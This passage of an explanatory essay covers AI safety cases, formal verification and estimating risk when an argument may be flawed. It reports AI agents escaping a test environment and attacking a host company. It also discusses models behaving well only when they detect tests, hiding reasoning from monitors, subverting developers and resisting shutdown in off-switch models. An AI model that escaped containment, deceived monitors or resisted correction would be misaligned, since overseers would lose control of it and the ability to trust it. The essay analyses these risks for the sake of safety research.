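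The same thing can happen with a model that can detect tests. Two sets of evaluations may look independent because different teams wrote them, but if the model behaves well whenever it detects an evaluation, both sets share the same weakness. A different kind of evidence, such as evidence about what training rewarded, would help more than a third set of evaluations.

### Outside reviewers and later evidence

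The people who build a system tend to share assumptions about it and usually want it to go ahead. An outside reviewer is more likely to think of a defeater they have missed and has less reason to ignore it. Lee and colleagues propose that developers build the case, a government body or accredited third party check it, and a registry keep the approved versions so that overseers can trace changes. An outsider can find gaps in the reasoning from the finished document alone, but needs access to the system to check the evidence.

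A safety case also has to change after deployment. Suppose the clinic follows up the first 400 emergencies that come through its website and finds that the checker missed five. If the true miss rate were one in 500, the chance of five or more misses would be about one in 700, so the clinic should withdraw the first sub-claim and probably the checker too. If a supplier owns the underlying model, it could replace the model overnight, and the 3,000 test records would then be evidence about a system the clinic no longer uses. Lee and colleagues therefore want to connect claims to live measurements, so that a change in the system or its performance prompts a review of the case.

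Later evidence works well for mistakes that are fairly common and survivable. It helps much less with catastrophes, because there may be no record of smaller failures to learn from, and after the first large one it may be too late. A developer worried about catastrophe has to rely more on the other methods.

### Confirmation bias

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at MIT, argued in 2011 that the safety case format encourages people to look for evidence that a system is safe and give less attention to evidence that it isn't. Engineers already try to build safe systems and convince themselves that they have succeeded, so in her view safety analysis adds something only if it tries to show how the system could cause harm.

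Eliminative argumentation partly addresses the author's bias, since the author has to list reasons why the claim might be false. But an author who wants the case to succeed can list weak objections and defeat them all. It is safer to have someone else list the objections. Clymer and colleagues suggest that reviewers should also read a "risk case", which argues that the system is dangerous. Feakins and colleagues object that the British Ministry of Defence considered and rejected risk cases, and that risk cases were originally meant to replace safety cases, not accompany them. This is a fair criticism of the scholarship, but it doesn't explain why a separate author arguing the other side would fail to reduce bias.

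Leveson's criticism is strongest where a company has already decided to release a system and needs a document to justify it. Engineers call the result "paper safety", a term Feakins and colleagues take from the inquiry into the loss of a Nimrod, a British military aircraft. No notation prevents this, so someone has to be able to stop the release if the case is poor.

### The York critique

Feakins, Habli and Morgan work at the University of York, where much of the research on safety cases began. They point out that AI researchers justify safety cases by citing their track record in other industries. That record is no reason to trust safety cases for AI that leave out the methods those industries use.

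Feakins and colleagues object mainly that most of the AI proposals start the safety case too late, when the model is finished and developers must decide whether it is safe to deploy. In established practice, engineers begin the safety case when they begin the design and maintain it until they retire the system. They give the example of aerospace, where a plane is safe because of decisions engineers made throughout its development, not merely because it didn't crash during tests. Feakins and colleagues would include decisions about training data and model architecture in the case, along with the company's safety culture. Because a more capable system arguably needs a more careful organisation around it, they criticise researchers at the UK AI Security Institute for implying that arguments about organisational culture matter only for less capable systems.

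They also find the AI proposals unclear about hazards. Clymer and colleagues define a catastrophe as billions of dollars in damage or thousands of deaths. Giving a system the wrong goal is a well-established hazard, but this definition leaves it unclear whether a developer should record a wrong goal that has so far caused only minor harm. A conventional hazard log would include it, with the name of the person responsible for dealing with it.

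The top claim in their alternative is that a frontier system does not lead to catastrophic impact. Below it are two hazardous events: the model deceives its developers about its aims, or it helps someone build a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. For each, the developer gives evidence from development, deployment and the period afterwards. In the weapons example, the developer first considers removing the hazard altogether, but the training data are too vast for it to remove every relevant fact. The developer therefore trains the model to refuse, adds a further safeguard because this training is imperfect, and records the risk that remains. A named "risk owner" then decides whether to accept that risk.

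Some of the difference from aerospace practice is unavoidable. Aircraft engineers can rely on early decisions because they have good theories of how a wing's design affects its behaviour. Nobody has a comparable theory for neural networks. A developer might filter weapons research out of the training data, but would still have to test whether the model could work out the missing information. Evidence from development therefore cannot support a safety case as strongly as it does in aerospace, but it is still valuable as a separate line of evidence. For instance, it can show whether training rewarded deception, which tests of the finished model might miss if the model deceives well.

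The complaint about timing also applies less to Buhl and colleagues, who cover decisions about development as well as deployment. Feakins and colleagues acknowledge that the Buhl paper discusses the whole life of a system, though only briefly.

British regulators ask companies to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until any further reduction would cost grossly more than it was worth. In the York proposal, Feakins and colleagues think this principle would help with even a very small risk of human extinction, for which the severity seems infinite. But if the severity is infinite, no cost is too high, and the developer could never stop reducing the risk. If the severity is finite, someone has to estimate it. Either way, developers would also need a fixed limit on the total risk.

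### Whether companies will produce them in time

Ryan Greenblatt of the AI safety organisation Redwood Research raised a more practical objection in January 2025. He doubted that AI companies would produce high-assurance safety cases if very powerful systems arrived within a few years. Such a case would have to show that the risk of catastrophe was very low, so a company would need much better security than companies have now and much stronger evidence that its models were not secretly working against it. This might take years, and competitors would not wait.

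Later that year, Greenblatt argued that companies should publish risk reports instead of safety cases. A risk report estimates the risk and explains the estimate, and it can conclude that the risk is high. Someone writing a safety case has to conclude that the system is safe enough, and Greenblatt thought this pressure would make people's beliefs about the risk less accurate. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case already involves collecting evidence about risk throughout development, and that his criticism applies to a kind of safety case they also oppose.

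The choice between a safety case and a risk report depends largely on who can act on them. If a regulator can refuse permission, a safety case puts the burden of proof on the developer, and failure to make the case is a reason to stop. If a company will go ahead anyway, as Greenblatt expected, a failed safety case may never become public, whereas people can at least learn from an honest risk report what danger they are in.

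Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published a pilot report of this kind in October 2025. It concluded that there was a very low but not negligible risk that its models, chiefly Claude Opus 4, would act on their own in ways that contributed to a later catastrophe. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the report and agreed with the overall conclusion but not with all the reasoning, so readers could see where an informed outsider thought the argument was weak.

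### OpenAI's cases for training runs

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke out of their test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. This happened before any release, when a safety case for deployment would not yet have applied. On 28 September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* proposed requiring developers to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. Ideally this would be a full safety case, which OpenAI called an "aspirational north star". OpenAI acknowledged that such cases would be hard to make as rigorous as those for aviation or nuclear power, because new behaviour emerges at each level of capability.

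The guidelines cover three kinds of protection: training that avoids rewarding bad behaviour, containment of the model, and monitoring. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer* (2026) describes one rule meant to keep the evidence reliable. The automated graders that reward a model should not see its written reasoning. If they did, training could teach the model to write innocent-looking reasoning that hides bad intentions from monitors.

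Bu Shuqing's *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* (2026), a report for a Chinese financial news site, describes how OpenAI plans to review the cases. Another staff member writes a dissent report, identifying holes in the case and estimating the risk separately, and the training team has to respond. The case then goes to senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, each of whom can veto the run. Auditors get enough access to check whether the case is sound. If someone discovers a problem that might invalidate it, such as a new security flaw, OpenAI is to activate a plan for pausing all affected runs.

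The dissent report is a direct answer to Leveson. The pause plan treats the safety case as fully defeasible, because a new defeater can suspend the decision as well as the argument. However, everyone with a veto works for a company that wants the run to succeed.

The September guidelines covered neither internal use of a model nor its public release. By 18 November, according to OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), the company had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move from research to internal use, and another before public release. OpenAI also said the new requirements were slowing its releases. It relies mainly on containment and monitoring during training, when it is least sure of the model's aims, and more on the model's own good behaviour later. This approach is closer to the York idea of a safety case that follows a system through its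 life, though it starts later than the design stage.

OpenAI also signed agreements on 16 November with four outside organisations, METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire, whose assessments are meant to complement its safety cases. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), Zvi Mowshowitz welcomes the choice of assessors but objects that they do not get the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised in September.

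Apollo has a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to assess four claims:

1. Training did not give models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions.
2. Demanding tests do not provoke models into subversion.
3. Models have not attempted subversion during internal use.
4. Monitors could detect the reasoning behind any subversion.

These four would make reasonable sub-claims in a trustworthiness argument, but they are not independent of each other. Claims 2 and 3 depend heavily on claim 4, because if a model could hide its reasoning well enough, Apollo might find no subversion in tests or internal use even if there was some. Claim 1 is the most independent, because Apollo can examine the training data and rewards without relying on what the model reveals.

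The publication terms also affect how much outsiders can check. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, including evidence behind Apollo's conclusions, but not just because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo cannot publish what it learns from talking to employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can report the refusal and explain how that limits its conclusions. Readers may therefore learn that evidence is missing without being able to judge how much it would have mattered.

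## What stays informal when a safety property has been proved

A developer who proves a safety property no longer needs an informal argument for the steps between premises and conclusion. Somebody still has to argue for the premises, and sceptics say that this is where the difficulty was all along. A proof leaves four claims to human judgement:

1. The specification expresses what people meant by "safe".
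2. The world model describes the system's surroundings, including anyone who might attack it.
3. The system that actually runs matches the one in the proof.
4. The proof tools work correctly.

A further proof can support parts of the last two claims, but it needs its own model and tools. All four claims have failed in practice, in systems much simpler than an AGI.

### "Provably secure" encryption

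MIRI's 2013 post uses an encryption system that Michael Rabin published in 1979 to explain why the phrase "provable security" can mislead. The sender turns the message into a number, squares it, and sends the remainder after division by a public number *n*. The recipient knows the two secret primes whose product is *n* and can use them to undo the squaring. Rabin proved that anyone who could undo the squaring efficiently without the primes could also factor *n* efficiently. Nobody has proved that factoring is hard, so the system's security depends on the assumption that it is, as well as on Rabin's proof.

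Ron Rivest, one of the inventors of RSA encryption, soon noticed that the proof did not cover an attacker who tricks the user into decrypting a number of the attacker's choice. Suppose *n* is 77. The attacker squares 10 to get 100, divides by 77, and sends the remainder, 23. Four numbers below 77 have squares that leave this remainder: 10, 32, 45 and 67. The user's software cannot determine which one the attacker started with. If it returns 45, the attacker subtracts 10 to get 35, which shares the factor 7 with 77, and so learns the secret primes, 7 and 11. An answer of 32 also reveals the primes, but 10 and 67 do not, so each attempt has about an even chance of success.

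Rabin's proof shows how to factor *n* using a machine that undoes the encryption. Rivest's attack uses the same calculation, with the victim decrypting messages in place of the machine. The theorem is still true, but it assumes an attacker who never sees a decrypted message.

MIRI gives two more examples of attackers who had information that designers had not considered. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed how to attack an early version of RSA by studying the error messages returned after failed attempts. Other attackers measure the power a computer uses or the radiation it gives off while it decrypts, which security proofs usually ignore because they describe only the calculation.

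Sometimes the proof itself is wrong. In 2007 Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme called OMS, with a four-page prose proof of one of its security theorems. Two years later Hwang and colleagues showed that the scheme was easy to break and that the proof contained an error nobody had noticed. A proof checker would have rejected the faulty step. OMS is therefore a reason to prefer machine-checked proofs, but no amount of proof checking would have removed the weakness in Rabin's system.

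### Bugs in verified software

Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, examined three research prototypes that came with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each had between 20,000 and 54,000 lines of code. In a distributed system, several computers have to keep their data consistent even though messages between them may arrive late, twice or not at all. The researchers spent more than eight months reading the code and testing it, partly with a tool that duplicated and reordered network messages and interrupted writes to disk.

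They found 16 bugs, none of them in the verified protocols that keep the computers consistent.

| Where the bugs were | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| The "shim layer", unverified code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk | 11 | A Chapar server that received an old update twice could overwrite newer data with it |
| The specification | 2 | IronFleet's specification did not require each request to take effect only once |
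| The verification tools | 3 | One tool reported that incorrect programs had passed |

Chapar's proof assumed a reliable network, but its servers exchanged updates through UDP, an internet protocol that can lose or duplicate messages. The developers correctly replied that the guarantee holds if the communication properties in their model hold. They had stated this premise, but the shim layer did not satisfy it.

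IronFleet's programmers wrote code to discard duplicate requests, although the specification didn't require it. Fonseca and colleagues disabled this code by changing seven lines, and the altered program still passed verification. The developers said they had known about the omission and didn't understand the property they had proved to include discarding duplicates. They added a comment to the code to make this clear. Two groups of experts read the same specification and expected different things from it, and no proof could show which expectation was right.

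The worst tool bug was in a script that read the verifier's output, not in the part of the verifier that reasons about proofs. The script stopped reading after the first message, so it missed a second message about the prover crashing. It then reported that the program had passed, even if the program asserted something false. The prover crashed on the researchers' machines because IronFleet's developers had packaged a 64-bit program with 32-bit libraries.

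For comparison, Fonseca and colleagues looked at a year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems. Of the 555 bugs, 12 were in the protocols, with at least one in each system. They warn against comparing the totals, since the unverified systems were larger and had many more users. In a reply on an engineers' mailing list, *Empirical Study on the Correctness of, Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Jones (2017) objects that the comparison should be with systems checked by other methods for the same money. This is a good objection, because the study shows where verified systems fail but not whether the developers would have done better to spend the effort on testing.

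Many companies verify only the design of a protocol and then write the program by hand, which leaves a wider gap between what was proved and what runs. Antithesis' *Finding bugs in Raft implementations* describes errors introduced at this step in programs based on Raft, the protocol Verdi also uses. The company sells software testing, so it has an interest in finding that proof is not enough. Even so, it thinks programmers who started without a formal specification would have made far more mistakes.

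The best evidence for verification comes from compilers, which translate programmers' code into processor instructions. Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011), in *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, built a tool that generates random C programs. They translated each program with several compilers, ran the results and compared the outputs. If a compiler's output differed from the majority, that compiler probably had a bug. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs. Every compiler they tested crashed on some valid programs and silently mistranslated others.

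One of them was CompCert, whose developers had verified most of the translation with the proof assistant Coq, since renamed Rocq. The researchers found six mistranslations in a part that the proof did not cover. In one, CompCert compared −1 with a number that was either 0 or 1 as if negative numbers did not exist, and got the wrong answer. They found two more bugs that came from CompCert's model of a processor. The model did not include the rule that a certain instruction can hold only a 16-bit number, so CompCert produced instructions that the processor could not carry out. Another program, the assembler, caught them.

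CompCert's main developer then extended the proof to cover more of the unverified part. Yang and colleagues spent about six CPU-years testing the development version and found no mistranslations. The stages that rearrange code to make it faster had produced bugs in every other compiler they tested, but not in CompCert, where the proof covered them. Regehr, a co-author of the study, later wrote that anyone who wants more confidence in CompCert must either check that its descriptions of C and of the processor are right or compare its output with that of other compilers. This takes judgement or testing but doesn't require rereading CompCert's proofs.

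### The off-switch theorem and a sign error

In *The Off-Switch Game*, Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) studied when a robot would let a person switch it off, and proved a safety property of an idealised AI system. The robot is considering an action whose value to the person is *U*. It does not know *U*, which may be negative, but its only aim is to do what is best for the person. It can act at once without consulting the person, switch itself off for a value of 0, or propose the action and wait for the person to either allow it or switch the robot off.

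The theorem assumes that the person is rational, which here means that they allow the action whenever *U* is zero or more and otherwise press the switch. Let Δ be the expected value of waiting minus the expected value of the robot's best alternative. Then

Δ = min{ E[*U* | *U* > 0] × P(*U* > 0), E[−*U* | *U* < 0] × P(*U* < 0) } ≥ 0

If the robot thinks that *U* could be either positive or negative, Δ is greater than zero and the robot strictly prefers to wait.

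Suppose the robot assigns *U* an 80% chance of being 10 and a 20% chance of being −20. Acting at once is worth 8 − 4 = 4 on average. Waiting is worth 8, because the person will stop the action if it is harmful. The robot therefore gains 4 by leaving the switch alone.

But people make mistakes. If the person makes the wrong choice with probability *e*, waiting is worth 8 − 12*e*, and the robot prefers to wait only if *e* is less than a third. If the robot were 99% sure that the action was good, *e* would have to be below about 2%. If it were completely sure, it would bypass the person if there were any chance of a mistake. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues think this is sometimes the right result, since a driverless car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child an off switch. But the property therefore depends on the robot having the right amount of doubt.

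*The Off-Switch Game* used particular probability distributions for the robot's beliefs and the person's mistakes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes these distributions as typically unrealistic and replaces them with arbitrary ones. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) rebuilds the model using a different branch of game theory and notes that a robot defers less if it is too certain of what an irrational person wants.

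Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, questioned a less obvious premise, that the programmers have described human values to the robot correctly. (CIRL is a framework in which a robot learns what a person values while acting on their behalf.) In his example, a safe action is worth 1 to the person, and a risky action is worth either 2 or −50, with equal probability. The robot has to learn which from the person's orders. There is a 10% chance that a sign error in its code makes it calculate the two possible values as 2 and 54. Both are more than the safe action's value, so the faulty robot takes the risky action whatever the person orders.

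The error and the bad outcome coincide 5% of the time, and the person loses 50 each time, which lowers the game's expected value by 2.5. The person can never gain more than 2, so they lose on average whatever orders they give. Adding an off switch does not help, because the faulty robot calculates that it would do worse by obeying it.

The person does better if the programmers hard-code the robot to shut down on command. The person can then order the safe action, and order a shutdown if the robot ignores it, for an average of 0.9. But if the robot can find a route that avoids the point where the switch works, the faulty version takes it and the losses return. Carey also considered rewarding the robot for shutting down. With a large reward, even a correctly programmed robot shuts down. With a reward equal to what it would otherwise expect to receive, the result depends on whether avoiding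 the switch slightly lowers or raises the robot's reward.

The 2016 theorem is still correct. It assumes that the robot draws the right conclusions about human values from what it sees, and a robot with a sign error does not. Carey designed his game to go wrong, so it shows that such a failure is possible but gives little evidence of how likely it is. The assumption still matters, because people want an off switch mainly for cases in which the designers have made a mistake. Carey argues for a guarantee that depends only on one small verified module, because that is easier to get right than a complete description of human values.

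Later theorems state more of their premises. In *Human Control* (2023), the proof that a CIRL agent will shut down when it should has four conditions, including that the person never asks for an unneeded shutdown and that the agent knows what the person has observed. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (2025) includes a specification gap among the premises of a negative result. It supposes that some catastrophes still earn the agent a positive reward, that shutting down earns nothing, and that the agent can tamper with its reward to get more than twice what it could earn honestly. Under those conditions, its theorem rules out corrigibility (willingness to accept correction or shutdown) for an agent that simply maximises expected reward. Explicit premises make these theorems much easier to compare with a real system, but someone still has to make the comparison.

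### Dickson's critique and the replies

In 2024 Andrew Dickson criticised the proposals of Tegmark, Omohundro, Dalrymple and their colleagues, arguing that formal verification would not provide strong guarantees against major AI threats in the near term. Nora Ammann, a co-author of the Guaranteed Safe AI paper, replied in early 2025, and Omohundro commented on both posts.

Dickson's main objection is that mathematicians prove things about symbols, not physical objects. Engineers at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory verified that the Perseverance lander's software would not fail because of certain internal flaws, but they had no proof that the lander would land safely on Mars. About half of all Mars missions have failed, and by one estimate software accounts for only a fifth of the risk.

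Ammann replies that a model can be accurate without being exact. For example, one that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees can be right without predicting the temperature itself. Dalrymple and colleagues took this approach with pedestrians. It meets the demand for precision, but somebody still has to establish that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees.

Ammann would also monitor the system while it runs and switch to a simpler backup controller if events departed from the model. The proof would then only need to show that, for the next step or two, the system will stay in a state from which the backup can return it to safety. This sensible design reduces the problem of a world model becoming less reliable over long periods, but the backup controller needs its own safety argument. Planning for a monitor also means accepting that the model may be wrong. A guarantee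 that depends on a model is still useful, so one critic went too far in commenting that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real.

Dickson doubts that anyone could prove a DNA sequence harmless, since this would require simulating its effects on a whole human body for years. In 2022, researchers at the frontier of the field simulated one very simple cell for 20 minutes. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, most of them far more complicated.

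Ammann proposes a cruder test for viruses. A computer would check every protein in the virus against every protein on the surface of human cells, and reject the sequence if any pair might let the virus enter a cell. The test would also reject some useful gene therapies. Omohundro suggests a simpler approach, in which a biosafety board lists the permitted sequences and the proof shows only that the machine cannot make anything else.

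Both replies make the proof easier by relying more on judgement elsewhere. Ammann's test assumes that a harmful virus must enter cells as the model describes, and Omohundro's machine is only as safe as the board's list. Omohundro's version is more realistic because the proof is about access to a machine, which engineers understand much better than disease. It is also narrower than the 2023 example he gave with Tegmark, which required a proof that the design itself was safe.

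Even a perfect model would need measurements to start from. Dickson points out that a map of about a millionth of a human brain took years to make and filled 1.4 petabytes. Ammann answers that a model that only sets limits does not need every detail of the starting conditions. Her answer is convincing for power grids and supply chains, two of her examples. She accepts that the method is unsuitable for making chatbots safe, because natural language is too open for anyone to specify safety formally. This is a large concession, since the most widely used AI systems communicate in natural language.

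Dickson expected AI to get better at proving theorems, but saw little evidence that it would soon help much with world models and specifications. Ammann expected AI assistants to help with all three while people audited the results. ARIA's decision to stop its machine-learning competition supports her view of how fast AI would progress. But under her own 2026 thesis, people still have to check the specifications and assumptions, which Dickson had thought was the harder part.

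Someone who receives a proof about a DNA synthesiser does not know whether the proof describes the machine in front of them, which might have a manufacturing defect or a hidden back door. Someone who uses a chatbot over the internet knows even less. Ammann proposes using cryptography to tie each proof to one system and building hardware that reveals tampering. Users would still have to trust whoever built and inspected the hardware, although, as Omohundro stresses, anyone can check the proof itself without trusting an expert.

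Omohundro cites bridges as evidence that engineers can already make physical systems safe by following design rules. A proof assistant could confirm that a new design follows them. A commenter replied that he could easily design a bridge that followed all the rules and still deliberately make it collapse. The rules work because the engineers who use them are trying to build a good bridge. Omohundro agreed that current practice would not withstand a powerful adversary, and said this was why people need formal guarantees.

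The commenter's point makes the specification gap more serious for AI than for ordinary software. IronFleet's programmers made it discard duplicate requests because they knew users would want this, although the specification did not require it. An AI that searches for any program satisfying the specification has no such reason to include the extra code. A malicious AI could look for a program that can be proved to meet the specification but doesn't do what the user wants. As people give more work to an untrusted AI, the specification has to rule out more by itself.

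### What proof gains

Dickson gives good reasons to doubt that anyone will soon prove an AI system safe in the world at large. Those reasons give weaker support to the idea that proof merely moves the informal argument elsewhere, because the argument that remains can be much smaller. For example, users of the CompCert compiler don't have to trust the rules for rearranging code that its proof covers, as users of an ordinary compiler do. They still have to trust the descriptions of C and the processor, the unverified parts of the compiler, and Coq.

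A smaller set of assumptions is also easier to test. The bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found were in components that typically contain only a few hundred lines. They then built tests for those components that detect 13 of the 16 bugs. One of the tests makes random changes to a verified program and checks whether it still passes verification. If the program passes after losing a feature that users need, the specification is incomplete. For IronFleet's missing requirement, finding such a change took between 18 and about 8,000 attempts on average, depending on the function. This method would not work on an informal argument, because there is no automatic way to tell whether the conclusion still follows after a premise changes.

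Machine checking also removes hidden gaps between the steps of a proof. With a checker, the designers of OMS would have had to repair their proof or state the missing claim as an assumption, where a critic could find it. Checking Rabin's proof would not have revealed the threat from chosen messages, because the proof had no gap. Stating a premise also does not ensure that anyone tests it, as Chapar's assumption of a reliable network shows.

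The advantages of formal verification are greatest when the property concerns a program and its immediate surroundings. The off-switch theorem has a short proof, but its premises are about how people make decisions and whether programmers have described human values correctly. Checking the proof by machine would add very little confidence, because hardly anyone doubts its steps.

### What would settle the dispute

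If someone proved a property of a deployed AI system, and the proof's premises held up under independent criticism, that would be strong evidence that proof can replace most of an informal argument. In early 2025, even a defender of Guaranteed Safe AI who thought it unfair to call the idea "vaporware" agreed that there were no compelling demonstrations yet.

Containing an AI agent would be a suitable test, and ARIA is already funding work on verified software for this purpose. The property to prove might be that no program the agent starts can send data out of the container except through one monitored channel. The developers would publish the specification and every premise they knew of, including those about the hardware. To meet Jones's objection, a second team would spend the same amount securing a similar container by testing and expert review. Outside attackers, using AI systems, would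 then try to break out of both containers.

If the attackers escaped much less often from the verified container, and only by violating premises on the published list, proof would have made the informal argument small enough for people to manage. If they kept escaping through routes nobody had thought to list, such as a side channel in the processor, Dickson's doubts would apply even to software, where he expected verification to work best. If both containers held equally well, the same money spent on other methods would have achieved as much as the proof.

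## How much confidence an informal argument can carry

Even after a successful proof, part of the case for safety is still informal, and somebody has to decide how far to trust it. The people making the argument can estimate how likely a catastrophe is if their reasoning is right, but a decision-maker also needs to know how likely that reasoning is to be wrong, and how dangerous the system would be if it is.

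### The risk that the argument is wrong

Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, combine these questions in one formula. Let *X* be the catastrophe and *A* the statement that the safety argument is sound. Then

P(*X*) = P(*X* | *A*) × P(*A*) + P(*X* | not *A*) × P(not *A*)

A risk report gives only P(*X* | *A*), the probability of a catastrophe *X* if the report's argument *A* is sound. Readers tend to treat this figure as P(*X*), the overall probability of the catastrophe.

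When the stated risk is very small, checking the argument does more good than refining the estimate. Suppose experts argue that the risk is one in a million. If one such argument in a hundred is flawed, and the risk is one in a thousand when the argument is flawed, the total risk is about 11 in a million: 0.99 in a million from the case where the argument is sound and 10 in a million from the case where it is flawed. If the experts refined their estimate from one in a million to one in a billion, the total would fall only to 10 in a million. If reviewers halved the chance of a flaw instead, it would fall to 6 in a million.

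When an argument concludes that a catastrophe is impossible, the remaining risk comes from the chance that the argument is flawed. Allowing for that chance hardly matters when the estimated risk is larger. If experts had put the risk at 10%, for example, the correction would change it to 9.9%.

A risk estimate of one in a billion has almost no room to fall, so nearly any plausible value of P(*X* | not *A*) raises the total. Ord and colleagues acknowledge that with ordinary estimates, a flaw in the argument can also mean that the true risk is lower than the estimate.

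The main example is the Large Hadron Collider, which critics feared might create a black hole that would consume the Earth. The physicists Giddings and Mangano published a safety analysis in 2008 with three layers. First, several physical theories imply that such a black hole would evaporate almost at once. Second, if it didn't, the danger should already be evident from the black holes that cosmic rays produce, unless black holes can quickly lose their electric charge, which current physics makes unlikely. Third, if they can lose their charge quickly, they would either grow too slowly to matter or would already have destroyed stars that astronomers can still see.

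Ord and colleagues praised this design because a mistake in one layer does not undermine the others, though all three layers depend on current physics. They still thought the analysis was insufficient. If society would accept at most 1,000 expected deaths, and the Earth had 6.5 billion people, the total risk had to be below about one in 6.5 million. Even if only one argument of this quality in 10,000 was flawed, the risk if this one was flawed had to be below about 0.15%, and nobody had justified such a low figure.

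*Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that Mangano cited probabilities of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰ at an Oxford conference. If the chance of a flaw in the theory were one in a billion, and the chance of disaster given a flaw were also one in a billion, the chance of disaster from a flaw would be 10⁻¹⁸, which is 10²² times higher. A figure like 10⁻⁴⁰ can be the probability of disaster if the theory is correct, but not the overall probability, because nobody can be that sure of the theory.

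The formula also applies to proofs. For a verified system, *A* includes the premises that the proof leaves to human judgement, so machine checking does not reduce P(not *A*) to zero.

### The term nobody can measure

P(*X* | not *A*) is a guess, and Ord and colleagues call it the hardest part of the formula to estimate. The table below gives the total risk, in chances per million, when the argument's estimate is one in a million.

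| Chance that the argument is flawed | Risk if flawed: 1 in a million | Risk if flawed: 1 in 1,000 | Risk if flawed: 1 in 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 1 | 2 | 101 |
| 1 in 100 | 1 | 11 | 1,001 |
| 1 in 10 | 1 | 101 | 10,001 |

The answers vary by a factor of 10,000, so the formula cannot replace judgement about P(*X* | not *A*), the probability of catastrophe if the argument is unsound. Much of the dispute about AGI is over this term. MIRI's view that an AI without a proof "definitely won't work" amounts to putting it close to one. On that view, an informal argument that is 99% likely to be sound still leaves about a 1% risk of catastrophe. Someone who expects most AI systems to behave tolerably by default might put the term at one in a thousand and find the same argument reassuring.

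A reader might be 90% sure that the GOLEM argument is sound, and think that if it is unsound, the system has a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe. The total risk is then at least 5%, however small the risk would be if the argument were sound. Careful reasoning can reduce the 10% chance that the argument is unsound, but reducing the 50% chance of catastrophe if it is unsound requires evidence from outside the argument, such as the presence of a separate safeguard.

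Both terms must use the same definition of a flaw. If a misprint counts, most long arguments are flawed, but the risk given a flaw is low. If only mistakes that overturn the conclusion count, fewer arguments are flawed and the risk given a flaw is higher. Multiplying the rate of misprints by the risk given a mistake that overturns the conclusion would exaggerate the total risk.

Some critics object that this reasoning would forbid everything, since nobody can rule out that dropping a pencil will destroy the world. Ord and colleagues reply that no plausible mechanism connects the two, so not dropping the pencil is just as likely to cause disaster, and the risks cancel out. This reply doesn't apply to AGI, because people have described specific mechanisms by which it might cause harm, such as goal drift.

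### Errors in mathematics and science

*The Existential Risk of Math Errors*, an essay on how often mathematicians are wrong, relies almost entirely on anecdotes because hardly anyone has measured the rate. Ralph Boas, who edited the journal *Mathematical Reviews*, reportedly said that most of the new results in the papers were true but that perhaps half the proofs were wrong. A mathematician friend of Anders Sandberg estimated that about 1% of papers were seriously flawed, though the two may have been counting different kinds of mistake.

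Theorems seem to survive much better than their proofs. When editors prepared David Hilbert's collected papers, they found so many errors that they hired Olga Taussky-Todd to correct them. After three years, she had corrected everything without major changes to the theorems, except for one late paper that claimed to prove the continuum hypothesis, a conjecture about infinite sets.

The conclusion of a flawed mathematical proof may still be true, because mathematicians usually try to prove statements they already have other reasons to believe, such as examples they have checked. This gives little support to informal safety arguments, because the first person to argue that a new kind of AGI is safe has no examples to check. They may also want the conclusion to be true because they hope to build the system.

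To estimate how often papers across science are seriously flawed, Ord and colleagues use retractions, in which a journal withdraws a published paper. About six papers in 100,000 in a large biomedical database had been retracted. A statistical model estimated that the rate would be between one in 1,000 and one in 100 if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. Some retractions are for misconduct, but most follow honest mistakes. Ord and colleagues treat the retraction rate as a lower limit on the rate of serious flaws, because journals retract only papers whose flaws are serious and easy to see.

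They also divide the ways an argument can fail into three, and multiply the probabilities that each part holds up:

P(*A*) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate, given the theory) × P(calculation is correct)

Calculations go wrong even when lives depend on them. Hospital staff make mistakes in about 1–2% of drug doses. Risk analysts probably do better and have more time to check, but Ord and colleagues think one mistake in 1,000 simple calculations is a reasonable guess.

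The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test had an adequate theory but a poor model. They expected a yield of 4 to 8 megatons and got 15 because they had left out a reaction involving one form of lithium. The fallout killed a Japanese fisherman. Lord Kelvin's estimate that the Earth was 20 to 40 million years old was wrong because his theory was inadequate. Nobody yet knew that radioactive decay produces heat.

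A safety argument about a learned system is weakest in its theory, because nobody can yet predict what goals training will produce. Correct arithmetic and a detailed model of the system's environment cannot make up for this weakness.

Physicists also made a mistake in a safety argument for an earlier machine, the Relativistic Heavy Ion Collider in New York. Some people feared that it might create "strange matter", which could convert the whole planet into more strange matter. An influential analysis used about 30 steps to put the risk below two in a billion per year of operation. Even if each step had only a one-in-10,000 chance of error, the chance of at least one error would be about 0.3%, far higher than the analysis's limit on the risk itself.

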